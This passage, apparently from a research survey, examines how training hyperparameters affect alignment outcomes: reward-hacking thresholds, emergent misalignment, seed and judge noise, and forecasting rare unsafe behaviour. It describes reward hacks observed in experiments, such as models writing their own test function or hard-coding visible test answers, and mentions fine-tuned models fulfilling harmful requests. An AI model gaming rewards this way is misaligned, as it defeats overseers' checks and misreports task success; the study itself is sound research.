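*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to a threshold. Its reward model compresses each answer into a small set of numbers, discarding details that don't help predict human preferences. One coefficient sets the strength of this compression, and another sets the penalty for answers whose compressed form is unusual compared with the supervised model's answers. On Llama2-7B, reward hacking appeared late in training when either coefficient was below 0.1, and was absent or effectively suppressed at 0.1 or above. The value of 0.1 also gave the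 highest win rates.

The candidate values the team lists for each coefficient are a factor of ten apart. With that spacing, a gradual change between 0.01 and 0.1 looks like a threshold at 0.1. The measure of reward hacking also makes the change look somewhat more abrupt, because it counts only answers unusual enough to pass a statistical cut-off. The result is useful for choosing a setting, but it doesn't establish how steep the edge is.

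Some responses rise and then fall as a hyperparameter increases. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the harmfulness of a fine-tuned model peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. A two-level factorial design would need centre runs to detect such a peak.

### When training flips from reducing to increasing reward hacking

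Li, Pandey and Chen (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026) measured a change of direction under unusually well-controlled conditions. They used reinforcement learning to train a tiny transformer (101,706 parameters) on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could compute each one's probability exactly.

An automatic checker rewarded the right answer to each problem and, by mistake, one wrong answer. The team kept the number of these mistakes constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. The hack fraction, the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, was about 13% before reinforcement learning.

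Training reduced the hack fraction to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but the fraction ended at 16% on average when all 64 problems shared one. This happened because all the problems train the same weights, so accepting the shared answer on one problem makes it more probable on every problem, and rejecting it makes it less probable. The effect disappeared when the team gave every problem its own copy of the model.

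Their analysis gives an approximate rule for a simplified case. Let $u$ be the share of problems that accept the wrong answer and $\bar V$ the share of all the model's answers that the checker accepts. The wrong answer gains on the right one if

$$u > \bar V$$

As the model improves, $\bar V$ rises, so a wrong answer may become more common early in training and less common later. The rule does not predict where a finished run will end up. In the experiments, training switched from reducing hacking to increasing it at $u = 0.27$ with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same problem, and at $u = 0.07$ with plain gradient descent.

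These crossing points are where a curve passes through zero. In the main experiment that curve rose gradually, so they aren't cliffs. In another experiment, the starting model was equally familiar with the wrong answer on all the problems, and the curve became a step. Training suppressed the wrong answer at every $u$ below 1 and stopped only when that answer wasn't rejected on any problem. The same hyperparameters can therefore produce a slope or a step, depending on the starting model.

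The learning rate also reversed the effect, and it is a hyperparameter, unlike the share $u$, which is a property of the checker. With a separate wrong answer for each problem, hacking fell in all ten seeds at learning rates up to $3 \times 10^{-3}$ and rose in all ten at $10^{-2}$ and above. With one wrong answer shared by all the problems, the hack fraction rose by an average of 3 points at $10^{-3}$ and 60 points at $3 \times 10^{-3}$. The checker's reward was almost identical at these two rates, so a lab watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference in hacking. The edge moved when the checker changed, so the learning rate and the checker interact.

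A stronger KL penalty did not always help. With separate wrong answers, raising the coefficient to 0.3 cancelled the reduction in hacking and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%, because it held the model to its original mixture of right and wrong answers.

This is clear evidence that a threefold change in learning rate can flip a safety response. But the model is very small, and the team deliberately taught it the wrong answers during supervised training. Large models discover exploits on their own, and the flip may look different in them.

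### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of an apparently sudden change in alignment. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. If this change happens abruptly during training, slightly more epochs could make a safe recipe unsafe.

Researchers often study emergent misalignment with low-rank adapters. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and training changes only those two thin matrices. The adapter's rank, a hyperparameter, is the number of columns in the first thin matrix. At rank 1, the adapter can change a weight matrix in only one direction. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the model transitions sharply between aligned and misaligned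 behaviour.

In July 2026, Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to replicate this in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. They used a single rank-1 adapter and, separately, rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence.

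Misalignment appeared with both ranks soon after training on the risky advice began. In the original data, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With that data, about 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced the misaligned answers, and with the rank-1 adapter a second round of risky advice no longer had much effect. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned a second time.

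The internal signs of a sharp transition were also unreliable. The team tracked the direction in which the adapter's weights moved, looking for a sudden turn that would mark a transition. With the rank-1 adapter, a turn appeared around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases. Across the experiments, such turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

The replication supports the existence of emergent misalignment but weakens the claim that it has a sharp, general threshold. It can't isolate the effect of rank, because the rank-32 runs also used half the learning rate, a different scaling factor and more adapters. To find out whether rank matters, a lab would need a factorial experiment that varies rank and those other settings.

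Rao and colleagues also discuss how a measurement can create an apparent jump. Suppose a model's average alignment score falls from 60 to 10 in steps of 10 points, and individual answers vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10. The share of answers below 30 then rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. Most of the rise happens in the middle three steps, although the model changed steadily. A lab that limits the share of bad answers still has to stay on the safe side of that edge, but it can predict the edge by fitting its surrogate model to the average score instead of the share below the cut-off.

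### Do the two bodies of evidence conflict?

Reports of smooth and sharp behaviour mostly don't conflict, because they cover different outcomes in different parts of the hyperparameter space. Lourie and colleagues studied loss and error rate in the better-performing part of the space, and they also found irregular behaviour among the worst configurations. The reports of sharp or reversing behaviour mostly concern forgetting, harmfulness and reward hacking, or configurations where training is close to breaking down.

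The forgetting experiments show that a region can be wide and smooth for one response and still contain the edge of another. Several learning rates gave nearly the same score on the new task, as one would expect near the top of a smooth surface. Across the same learning rates, earlier abilities went from almost intact to badly damaged.

A good region can also be narrow even when each response is acceptable over a wide range, because all the responses must be acceptable at once. Suppose that, with learning rates rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the model learns the task well between 0.3 and 0.9, learns to refuse harmful requests only above 0.4, and forgets too much above 0.5. Each condition allows at least half of the range, but all three hold only between 0.4 and 0.5. Adding conditions on more responses can shrink the region but not widen it.

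Sharpness is harder to judge from the published work. Most of the thresholds come from sweeps with a few widely spaced values, which can't distinguish a cliff from a steep slope. The 108-run safety grid doesn't resolve this either, because it lacks over-refusal results at the two highest learning rates. The evidence that loss surfaces are smooth is much stronger than the evidence that safety responses have cliffs, but smooth loss surfaces aren't evidence that safety responses are smooth.

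For now, it is reasonable to use a different assumption for each response variable. A quadratic or a Gaussian process is a sensible first model for capability scores near a working recipe. For unsafe answers and reward hacking, a lab should keep some runs spread over the whole space and check any predicted edge with runs on both sides.

### An experiment that would settle it

The deciding experiment would repeat the work of Lourie and colleagues with alignment outcomes. A team could take a small open model and a standard preference-optimisation recipe, draw about 500 random configurations of four or five hyperparameters, and measure unsafe answers, over-refusal and capability for each. It would then fit the noisy quadratic to each outcome. If the formula fits capability but not unsafe answers, the optimism about smooth surfaces isn't justified for safety.

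The team should then examine the edge directly. It could choose 20 pairs of configurations, each with one inside the limit on unsafe answers and one outside, and bisect the line between them five times. With four seeds per configuration, this takes 400 runs. Suppose the two ends of a line start at 2% and 40% unsafe answers. If the rate rises evenly along the line, five bisections shrink the difference between the endpoints from 38 points to about 1, but if the rate jumps abruptly at the edge, the difference stays near 38. A few extra runs spaced evenly along some of the lines would show whether they cross the edge more than once.

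Retraining eight configurations, ranging from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, 64 times each with different seeds would add 512 runs and show whether the results vary more near the edge. Some seeds there might give a safe model and others an unsafe one. The average over seeds could then change gradually across the edge even though every individual model is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

The whole experiment would take about 1,400 runs, far too many at full size but realistic with small models. Joshi and colleagues estimate that their entire study, which included hundreds of fine-tuning runs on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, used about 3,000 GPU-hours.

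## How far chance variation and unreliable judges blur the map

If a configuration gives 6% unsafe answers against a limit of 5%, the lab can't tell from one run whether the configuration is bad or the run was unlucky. It can use the next run to repeat the configuration with another seed or to try a new configuration. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) argue for repeating in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They ask reviewers to weigh single runs of five models against five runs of one model, especially when a paper claims that one model is safer than another. A lab looking for unknown failures has reason to try a new configuration instead, because a repeat reveals nothing about the rest of the space.

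### Seeds, answers and judges

A measured rate varies for three reasons. Training with another seed gives a different model. The same model can answer the same prompt differently, because language models usually generate each word partly at random. And the judge, which is usually another language model, mislabels some answers.

Suppose the lab trains a configuration with $R$ seeds and collects one answer from each model to each of $m$ test prompts. If the errors are independent, the average measured rate has variance

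$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{m}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$ is the variance between seeds, and the other two terms are the variances that sampling and random labelling errors add to a single label. For a measured rate $q$, their sum is at most $q(1-q)$.

Take a measured rate of 10%, a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, and 500 prompts. One run then has a standard deviation of

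$$\sqrt{0.03^2 + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{500}} \approx 0.033$$

or 3.3 points. Collecting five answers to every prompt reduces this only to 3.1 points, while training four seeds halves it to 1.6. More answers are cheap, but they can't reduce the variation between seeds.

### How much the seed matters

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on each of two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds each. After every epoch, they measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case, so a single run would have been enough to detect the increase, but its size depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, the share could be 73% or 82%.

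At such rates, sampling and labelling errors on 440 prompts have a standard deviation of at most 2 points. A 9-point range over five seeds suggests a total standard deviation of about 3.9 points, of which the seed accounts for about 3.3 once the variance from those errors is subtracted. The seed's effect is probably smaller in most cases, because this was the widest range in the study.

The team also compared a temperature of 0, which removes the randomness from the answers, with one of 0.7. The Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at 0.7, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team using only one seed might have concluded otherwise. Even repeated tests of the same model at 0.7 gave different scores. One model refused a request for abuse aimed at Asian students in one test and wrote the abuse in another.

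Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, split the variation more finely. They gave 75 small base models the same safety training with two seeds each, for 150 models in all. The base models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreaks, the pretraining run 32%, and the seed of the safety training 19% (95% interval from 11% to 37%). A lab that starts every run from the same base model avoids the first two sources, but its map may change when it pretrains its next base model.

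Reusing a seed doesn't make training fully repeatable, because GPUs can give slightly different results for the same calculation. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed. The resulting models were only slightly more similar to the original in which prompts they refused than models from other seeds were.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language ability rather than safety, found that changing only the training seed moved scores about twice as much as the sampling error usually reported. Sampling more answers from one model therefore can't replace retraining. *SHARD* (2026) didn't have the resources to retrain every model with several seeds, so it collected five answers to each of 50 prompts from finished models. It acknowledges that this measures only sampling variation.

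Repeats matter less when the effects are large. *DACE* (2026) describes safety training in which an attacking and a defending model improve against each other. Its main safety gains over an earlier method were 10 to 100 times the spread across three seeds. The team treats the smaller differences, in instruction following and in answering harmless requests, as noise. The difference is less clear-cut in a test across seeds in *SafeEvo* (2026), where attacks on a Mistral model succeeded 5.4 ± 2.4% of the time after an update to the parameters involved in refusing, and 12.6 ± 7.0% after an update to equally many random parameters.

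### Noise in hyperparameter sweeps

In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared their own algorithm with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They trained 1-billion-parameter models at a range of KL coefficients and plotted the final reward against the drift from the starting model. In theory, allowing more drift can't lower the highest reachable reward, but the measured rewards went up and down, which Brown and colleagues attribute to noise in training. Each run took about five hours on four GPUs, which limited how many repeats they could do.

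No theory predicts how the unsafe-answer rate should change with the KL coefficient. If one run in a sweep is much less safe than runs with similar coefficients, the cause could be a narrow range of coefficients that really does produce less safe models, or just an unlucky seed.

The sweep in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* raises the same problem. On the safety task, the best reward gains ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 across 13 PPO runs, but only from 1.89 to 2.12 across 13 GRPO runs. Two GRPO runs with the same listed hyperparameters scored 1.91 and 2.10, although they may have differed in a setting that the list omits.

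The team also ran both algorithms with five seeds, this time measuring the area under the curve of reward against drift:

| Task | Algorithm | Lowest of five seeds | Highest of five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | PPO | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Safety | GRPO | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Summarisation | PPO | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Summarisation | GRPO | 1.3 | 2.0 |

PPO beat GRPO on the safety task with every seed, but their ranges overlapped on summarisation. GRPO's safety score varied by about 10% between seeds and about 12% across the sweep. These two figures aren't directly comparable, but they are close enough that the sweep probably can't rank the GRPO settings. It can separate good PPO settings from bad ones.

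The team didn't repeat the whole sweep, so its results don't show whether the poor configurations vary more than the good ones. Poor configurations did vary more when Lourie and colleagues retrained image classifiers 128 times.

### When the judge creates a failure region

Random labelling errors average out over many answers, but a systematic error stays however many seeds and prompts the lab uses. If a judge catches a share $s$ of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the safe ones, a true rate $p$ becomes a measured rate of

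$$q = s\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

If a judge flags a share $s = 0.9$ of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share $a = 0.04$ of safe ones, a model that gives 2% unsafe answers will have a measured rate $q$ of 5.7%, which is over a 5% limit. The lab can estimate $s$ and $a$ by having people label a sample of answers, and then calculate the true rate, $p = (q-a)/(s-a)$.

The correction can be large. The judge that Chang and colleagues used often missed refusals and put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%. An audit against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Human labellers also disagree with each other. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers independently, and their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

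The formula works only if $s$ and $a$ are the same across the map. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* gives an example where they weren't. The team fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. For each pair of model and dataset, it tried four adapter settings, combining a rank of 16 or 64 with adapters on some or all of the linear layers. It tested the fine-tuned models on 1,840 unsafe prompts.

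Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, train a model to answer with a single letter or word. Some models then answered the safety prompts in the same way. The judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though a bare "B" is harmless. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored best on ARC had a measured harmfulness rate of 35.8%, up from 6.8% before fine-tuning. Much of that rise may come from mislabelled answers.

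A lab that trusted the judge would see a failure region and might add safety data, when the problem is that the model has overfitted to its task. The team recommends measuring perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns the text low probability. In the team's tests of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, measured harmfulness rose with perplexity.

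The choice of prompts and judge can also reverse a conclusion about coherent models. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. The two fine-tuning studies also disagree about epochs. Fraser and colleagues found that further epochs either raised harmfulness or left it level, while the later study found that safety usually got worse at first and then recovered. The studies used different datasets and settings, but also different main judges. Fraser and colleagues' judge counted fulfilled requests, while the later study's counted harmful answers, and these measures can move in opposite directions.

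A lab should have people check answers from several parts of the map, especially where capability is low or a predicted edge depends on a few runs. If the lab also saves every answer, it can relabel the map later with a better judge.

### Repeats or new configurations?

In the simplest version of the invented example, every run inside a pocket fails. Suppose instead that only a share $h$ of the seeds fail there. If the lab trains each configuration with $R$ seeds, its 64 runs cover $64/R$ random configurations, and the chance of at least one failure in pocket A is

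$$1 - \Big(1 - 0.04\,\big[1 - (1-h)^R\big]\Big)^{64/R}$$

| Plan | Every seed fails | Half of the seeds fail | One seed in ten fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 configurations, one seed each | 93% | 73% | 23% |
| 32 configurations, two seeds each | 73% | 62% | 22% |
| 16 configurations, four seeds each | 48% | 46% | 20% |

Testing a new configuration is always better for discovery than running a second seed, because the second seed helps only if the first one passed. When seeds rarely fail, the first one usually passes, so the advantage nearly disappears.

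Repeats are better for estimating how often a configuration fails. After a single failure, the lab can't tell whether half of the seeds fail there or one in a hundred. A single pass is weak evidence too, because a configuration in this pocket passes half the time. Five passes in a row would happen there only 3% of the time, so a lab should train several seeds of a configuration before adopting it.

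The lab also needs repeats to recognise false alarms. Suppose a typical safe configuration averages 3% unsafe answers, and its measured rate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. About 2.3% of safe runs then exceed a 5% limit by chance. In 64 single runs, the lab should expect about 1.4 false alarms and only 1.3 real failures from pocket A. If it retrains each failed configuration with two new seeds, the chance of at least one more failure is 75% for a real failure and 4.5% for a false alarm. This check takes five or six extra runs on average. The lab should leave the first result out of its estimate of the failure rate, because that result is why it retrained the configuration.

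It is therefore better to decide on repeats after seeing the first results. When half of the seeds fail, the lab finds pocket A 62% of the time with either 48 single runs or 32 configurations with two seeds each. The first design leaves 16 of the 64 runs for the configurations where a repeat would be most informative.

### Adding repeats to each design

When a lab changes one hyperparameter at a time, it should repeat the baseline most often, because every comparison uses it. With 20 changed settings, the comparisons are most precise if the baseline gets about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times as many seeds as each changed setting. In a full grid, the lab may only have enough compute to repeat the cells next to an apparent edge.

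A factorial experiment needs few exact repeats, because its effects are already averages over many runs. The centre runs measure chance variation only at the centre, so if results vary more near a corner, the results there will look more reliable than they are.

With random sampling, the lab can repeat any configuration, as long as it leaves those repeats out when it estimates how often runs fail. If half of the seeds in pocket A fail, the pocket adds 2 percentage points to the share of failing runs, even though it fills 4% of the space.

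In Bayesian optimisation, repeated runs help the surrogate separate noise from real changes. If two neighbouring configurations give 3% and 7%, the surrogate can fit the gap with either a short length scale or noise, and a few repeats can show which is right. The usual Gaussian process assumes the same noise variance everywhere, but the lab can give each configuration its own if the repeats show that the noise varies.

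Unreliable labels harm boundary mapping most. Bisection relies on every result, so one chance pass inside the pocket sends the search into the wrong half of the interval. If half of the seeds inside the pocket fail, the lab could train up to four seeds at each step and stop at the first failure. A point inside the pocket would then pass all four only 6% of the time. But a step takes about 1.9 runs inside the pocket and four outside, so tracing pocket A's four edges takes about 47 runs instead of 16.

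### Failures too rare for the test set

A run can land in a failure region and still pass its test if the bad behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 500 prompts misses it with probability $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$. If every model in pocket A is like that, and one bad answer counts as a failure, 64 random runs have a 64% chance of finding the pocket, compared with 93% if the test caught every bad model. Testing each model on 3,000 prompts raises the chance to 92% without more training.

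Much rarer behaviours can still matter, because users send far more prompts than a lab can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study this using a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. If $n$ prompts have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

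If each prompt has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering a behaviour, a 500-prompt test will reveal it only 0.5% of the time, but a million user prompts will almost certainly trigger it.

In practice, a few prompts often carry most of the risk. Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability of each test prompt and use the highest values to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a larger set. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They transform it to $\psi(n) = -\log(-\log Q(n))$ and use a result from the statistics of extremes, which suggests that for large $n$

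$$\log \frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi(n) + b$$

The method fits this line to the ten riskiest prompts and extends it to larger $n$. In tests of dangerous requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten when 900 prompts were used to predict the worst of 90,000. The method also gave useful forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions.

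The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be riskiest. They also rely on users' prompts resembling the test prompts, which they may not do when attackers adapt to the model. Measuring small probabilities requires sampling many answers. In their most realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts.

They forecast the behaviour of finished models and didn't compare training configurations, but a lab could use the forecast as the response it maps. Two models that both give no bad answers in 500 prompts look identical on an ordinary map, even if the riskiest prompt has a 1% chance of getting a bad answer from one and a one-in-a-million chance from the other. A map of the forecast could show the risk rising towards a pocket before any test answer is unsafe.

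## Whether small or short runs can stand in for full ones

The designs above all count full runs, in which the lab trains its real model to the end. With smaller or shorter runs, the lab could map the landscape much more densely for the same compute. In pretraining, where the amount of data usually grows with the model, compute rises with the square of model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* calculates that one run of a 1-billion-parameter model therefore uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

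A lab can save compute by training a smaller model, stopping runs early, or simulating the training. How well this works depends on what the lab wants to know. To find the best configuration, the lab only needs these substitutes to put good configurations near the top of the ranking, but to map failures, it needs them to show failures at the same configurations as full runs.

### Stopping weak runs early

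Successive halving trains many configurations for a short time, drops the worse half and trains the rest for longer, repeating this until one is left. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) extends this method and by default keeps the best third instead of the best half. The table shows one round with 81 configurations, the example number used in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026). Suppose a full run takes 810 training steps.

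| Stage | Configurations | Steps each has trained by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 10 |
| 2 | 27 | 30 |
| 3 | 9 | 90 |
| 4 | 3 | 270 |
| 5 | 1 | 810 |

If every stage restarts training from scratch, each stage takes 810 steps, so the whole round takes as many steps as five full runs. Continuing from saved models reduces the total to the equivalent of 3.7 full runs.

The lab still has to decide how many configurations to start with. Suppose two configurations would end full training with 4% and 6% unsafe answers. An early test is certain to rank them correctly only if each early result is within 1 percentage point of its final value. If results settle slowly, the lab should start fewer configurations and train each for longer, but it rarely knows in advance how quickly they will settle.

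Hyperband therefore runs several rounds, each starting with a different number of configurations and training steps. In this example it starts 81 configurations at 10 steps, 34 at 30, 15 at 90, 8 at 270 and 5 at the full 810. It tries 143 configurations in total and trains ten of them to the end, using about as much compute as 23 full runs. Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimisation methods on a range of deep-learning and kernel-based problems.

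Halving can also eliminate a recipe over a tiny difference in score. *Faynt* (2026), which trains agents to play the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee, used halving to tune pretraining. One recipe won the third stage by 0.000026 in loss, about as much as the score varied when the team re-evaluated identical weights. That recipe then got worse as training continued. The team kept both finalists. Safety results vary much more between seeds, so an alignment lab should keep nearly tied recipes for the next stage.

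### What short runs miss in post-training

In *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines*, Chwa, Wu and Lu (2026) tested early stopping on a pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, using ten medical datasets. Their shortened trials stopped halfway through supervised fine-tuning, and a statistical model predicted the score after reinforcement learning.

With full trials, random search found configurations with an average accuracy of 57.3%, and TPE found ones averaging 58.8%. Early-stopped trials used about a tenth of the compute, but the averages fell to 51.0% and 53.9%. The predictor ordered 76% of pairs of configurations correctly, but it put the best configuration first only 10% of the time.

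Chwa and colleagues' own method, AutoPipe, did much better. It ranks configurations using full runs on other datasets, then corrects the ranking with early-stopped trials on the new one. It reached 59.4% in 9.5 GPU-hours, while the best search with full trials reached 59.9% in 75.6. These GPU-hour totals exclude the earlier full runs. Without those runs, AutoPipe did about as well as the other early-stopped searches.

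Reinforcement learning causes a further problem, because a method that learns quickly may level off sooner. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the pass rate $R$ after compute $C$ with the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Take two invented recipes with $R_0 = 0.2$ and $B = 1$. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.5 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 0.6 and needs 3,000. After 1,000 hours the fast recipe leads 35% to 30%. The curves cross at 5,000 hours, and after 16,000 the slow recipe leads 54% to 48%.

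Khatri and colleagues therefore compare the fitted curves instead of the early scores. On an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the next 50,000. Such predictions work for stable recipes, but some options they tested became unstable only after about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found extrapolation highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning, where training was noisier. Both studies predict task performance, which may improve smoothly while the model's safety gets worse.

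The best hyperparameters can also depend on the length of the run. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) varied how many answers the model samples for each prompt. The best number increased with compute, so a search with short runs would choose one too small for full runs.

### Smaller models and pretraining loss

The most optimistic evidence on model size comes from *Small-Scale Experiments*, in which Lourie and three co-authors used random search to compare models of different sizes. As models grew from 4 million to 134 million parameters, the share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% to 28.1%, or from about 5 in 64 random runs to 18. The effective number of hyperparameters, estimated with the noisy quadratic, also fell towards one.

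If this trend continues, a lab can do its careful tuning on small models, and a modest tuning error will matter less on the large one. The search on small models has to be thorough, though. The team could not fit a reliable curve of loss against model size with 4 or 16 configurations at each size, and needed 256.

All of this concerns pretraining loss. Lourie and colleagues argue that loss can stand in for a model's abilities as long as the training data stays the same, and that changing the data breaks the connection. In alignment training, the share of safety data is itself a hyperparameter, so varying it changes the data. Lourie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of downstream tasks improved predictably with scale. They tried to model how the whole hyperparameter surface changes with size, but did not succeed consistently, even for loss.

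### Hyperparameter transfer

The best learning rate normally changes as a model gets wider. The maximal update parametrisation (μP) corrects for this by rescaling the initial weights and the learning rates of different layers, so that an update has a similar effect at any width. A lab can then find the best learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one, a method called μTransfer. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the inventors of μTransfer tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used the result to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

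μTransfer doesn't guarantee that the best batch size or training length will carry over. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best hyperparameters change with training length unless researchers adjust for it, and *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that the benefit appears mainly early in training. For large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their many subnetworks for each token, *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) considers reliable transfer an open problem.

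*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) develops a counterpart of this theory for fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. Each adapter is a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, one of which starts at zero and the other at random values. If $B$ starts at zero and the product isn't rescaled, quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate. If $A$ starts at zero instead, the best rate doesn't depend on the rank and follows the same rule as fine-tuning all the weights. In tests that included language tasks and reinforcement learning, learning rates tuned on adapters transferred reliably to full fine-tuning.

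A simple formula can work well in practice, but its constants differ between model families. Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, a guide from an AI company, recommends

$$\text{learning rate} = 5 \times 10^{-5} \times M \times \left(\frac{2000}{H}\right)^{P}$$

where $H$ is the model's width and $M$ is 10 for adapters and 1 for full fine-tuning. The exponent $P$ is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models, so doubling the width lowers the recommended rate by 5% for Qwen and 42% for Llama. The resulting loss was within 0.5% of the best from exhaustive sweeps. The factor of 10 comes from a common adapter set-up, described in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, and differs from the set-up in which Chen and colleagues could reuse the adapter's rate unchanged.

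Adapters have an advantage over small models for a safety map because the lab trains the full-size model with all its abilities. But these tests compared losses and task rewards, which can't show whether adapters and full fine-tuning become unsafe at the same settings.

### Small proxies in reinforcement learning

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* tests small models as stand-ins by searching for hyperparameters on a model of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, then training a larger model from the same family with the best configuration. Together with early stopping, this cut the average trial for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 8.8 hours to 0.59 hours. Given 48 hours, the method found configurations that averaged 79.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 78.1% for a Bayesian search on the large model.

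To check the rankings, the team trained the 0.5-billion and 7-billion models on the same five random configurations. The rank correlation was 0.90, meaning the two rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. Random rankings would agree at least this well about 4% of the time. This result is encouraging, but five configurations are very little data.

The team also found that learning rates above $5 \times 10^{-6}$ could look promising on the small model but make the large one overfit. The most influential hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, transferred worst, while the KL coefficient transferred better because it had little effect. This makes small models less useful for mapping, since a lab most needs to locate the edges of the influential hyperparameters.

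Small models can also show problems that larger ones don't. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026) trained web agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters in 18 runs. Moderate learning rates degraded the agent and high ones made it collapse, but one of the effects behind these failures appeared only in the smaller model. Some teams avoid this problem by tuning each model separately, as *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) did for the learning rate in reinforcement learning.

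### Simulating reward hacking before training

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) at Google Research published the most direct test on a safety failure in *SimHack*. They built a simulator that predicts when reward hacking will come to dominate a training run. For this they collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems, covering 33 recipes and about 9,000 GPU-hours.

They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. If a run never reaches that threshold, they count its last step as the onset.

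The runs contained two deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt referred to a function called `run_tests()` that would check the solution but didn't show it, so the model could write its own version that passed any solution. In the other, the reward checked only the examples shown in the prompt, so the model could hard-code their answers. An automatic detector checked each answer against a fuller set of tests and labelled it as correct, a hack or other.

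SimHack doesn't model the network's weights. For every training prompt, it stores the probabilities of the three kinds of answer, estimated at first by sampling from the untrained target model. It then repeats two steps:

1. It picks the prompts that the recipe would use next and draws simulated answers from their current probabilities.
2. It updates the probabilities for all prompts, including those not in the batch, according to which answers earned more reward than others to the same prompt.

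In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

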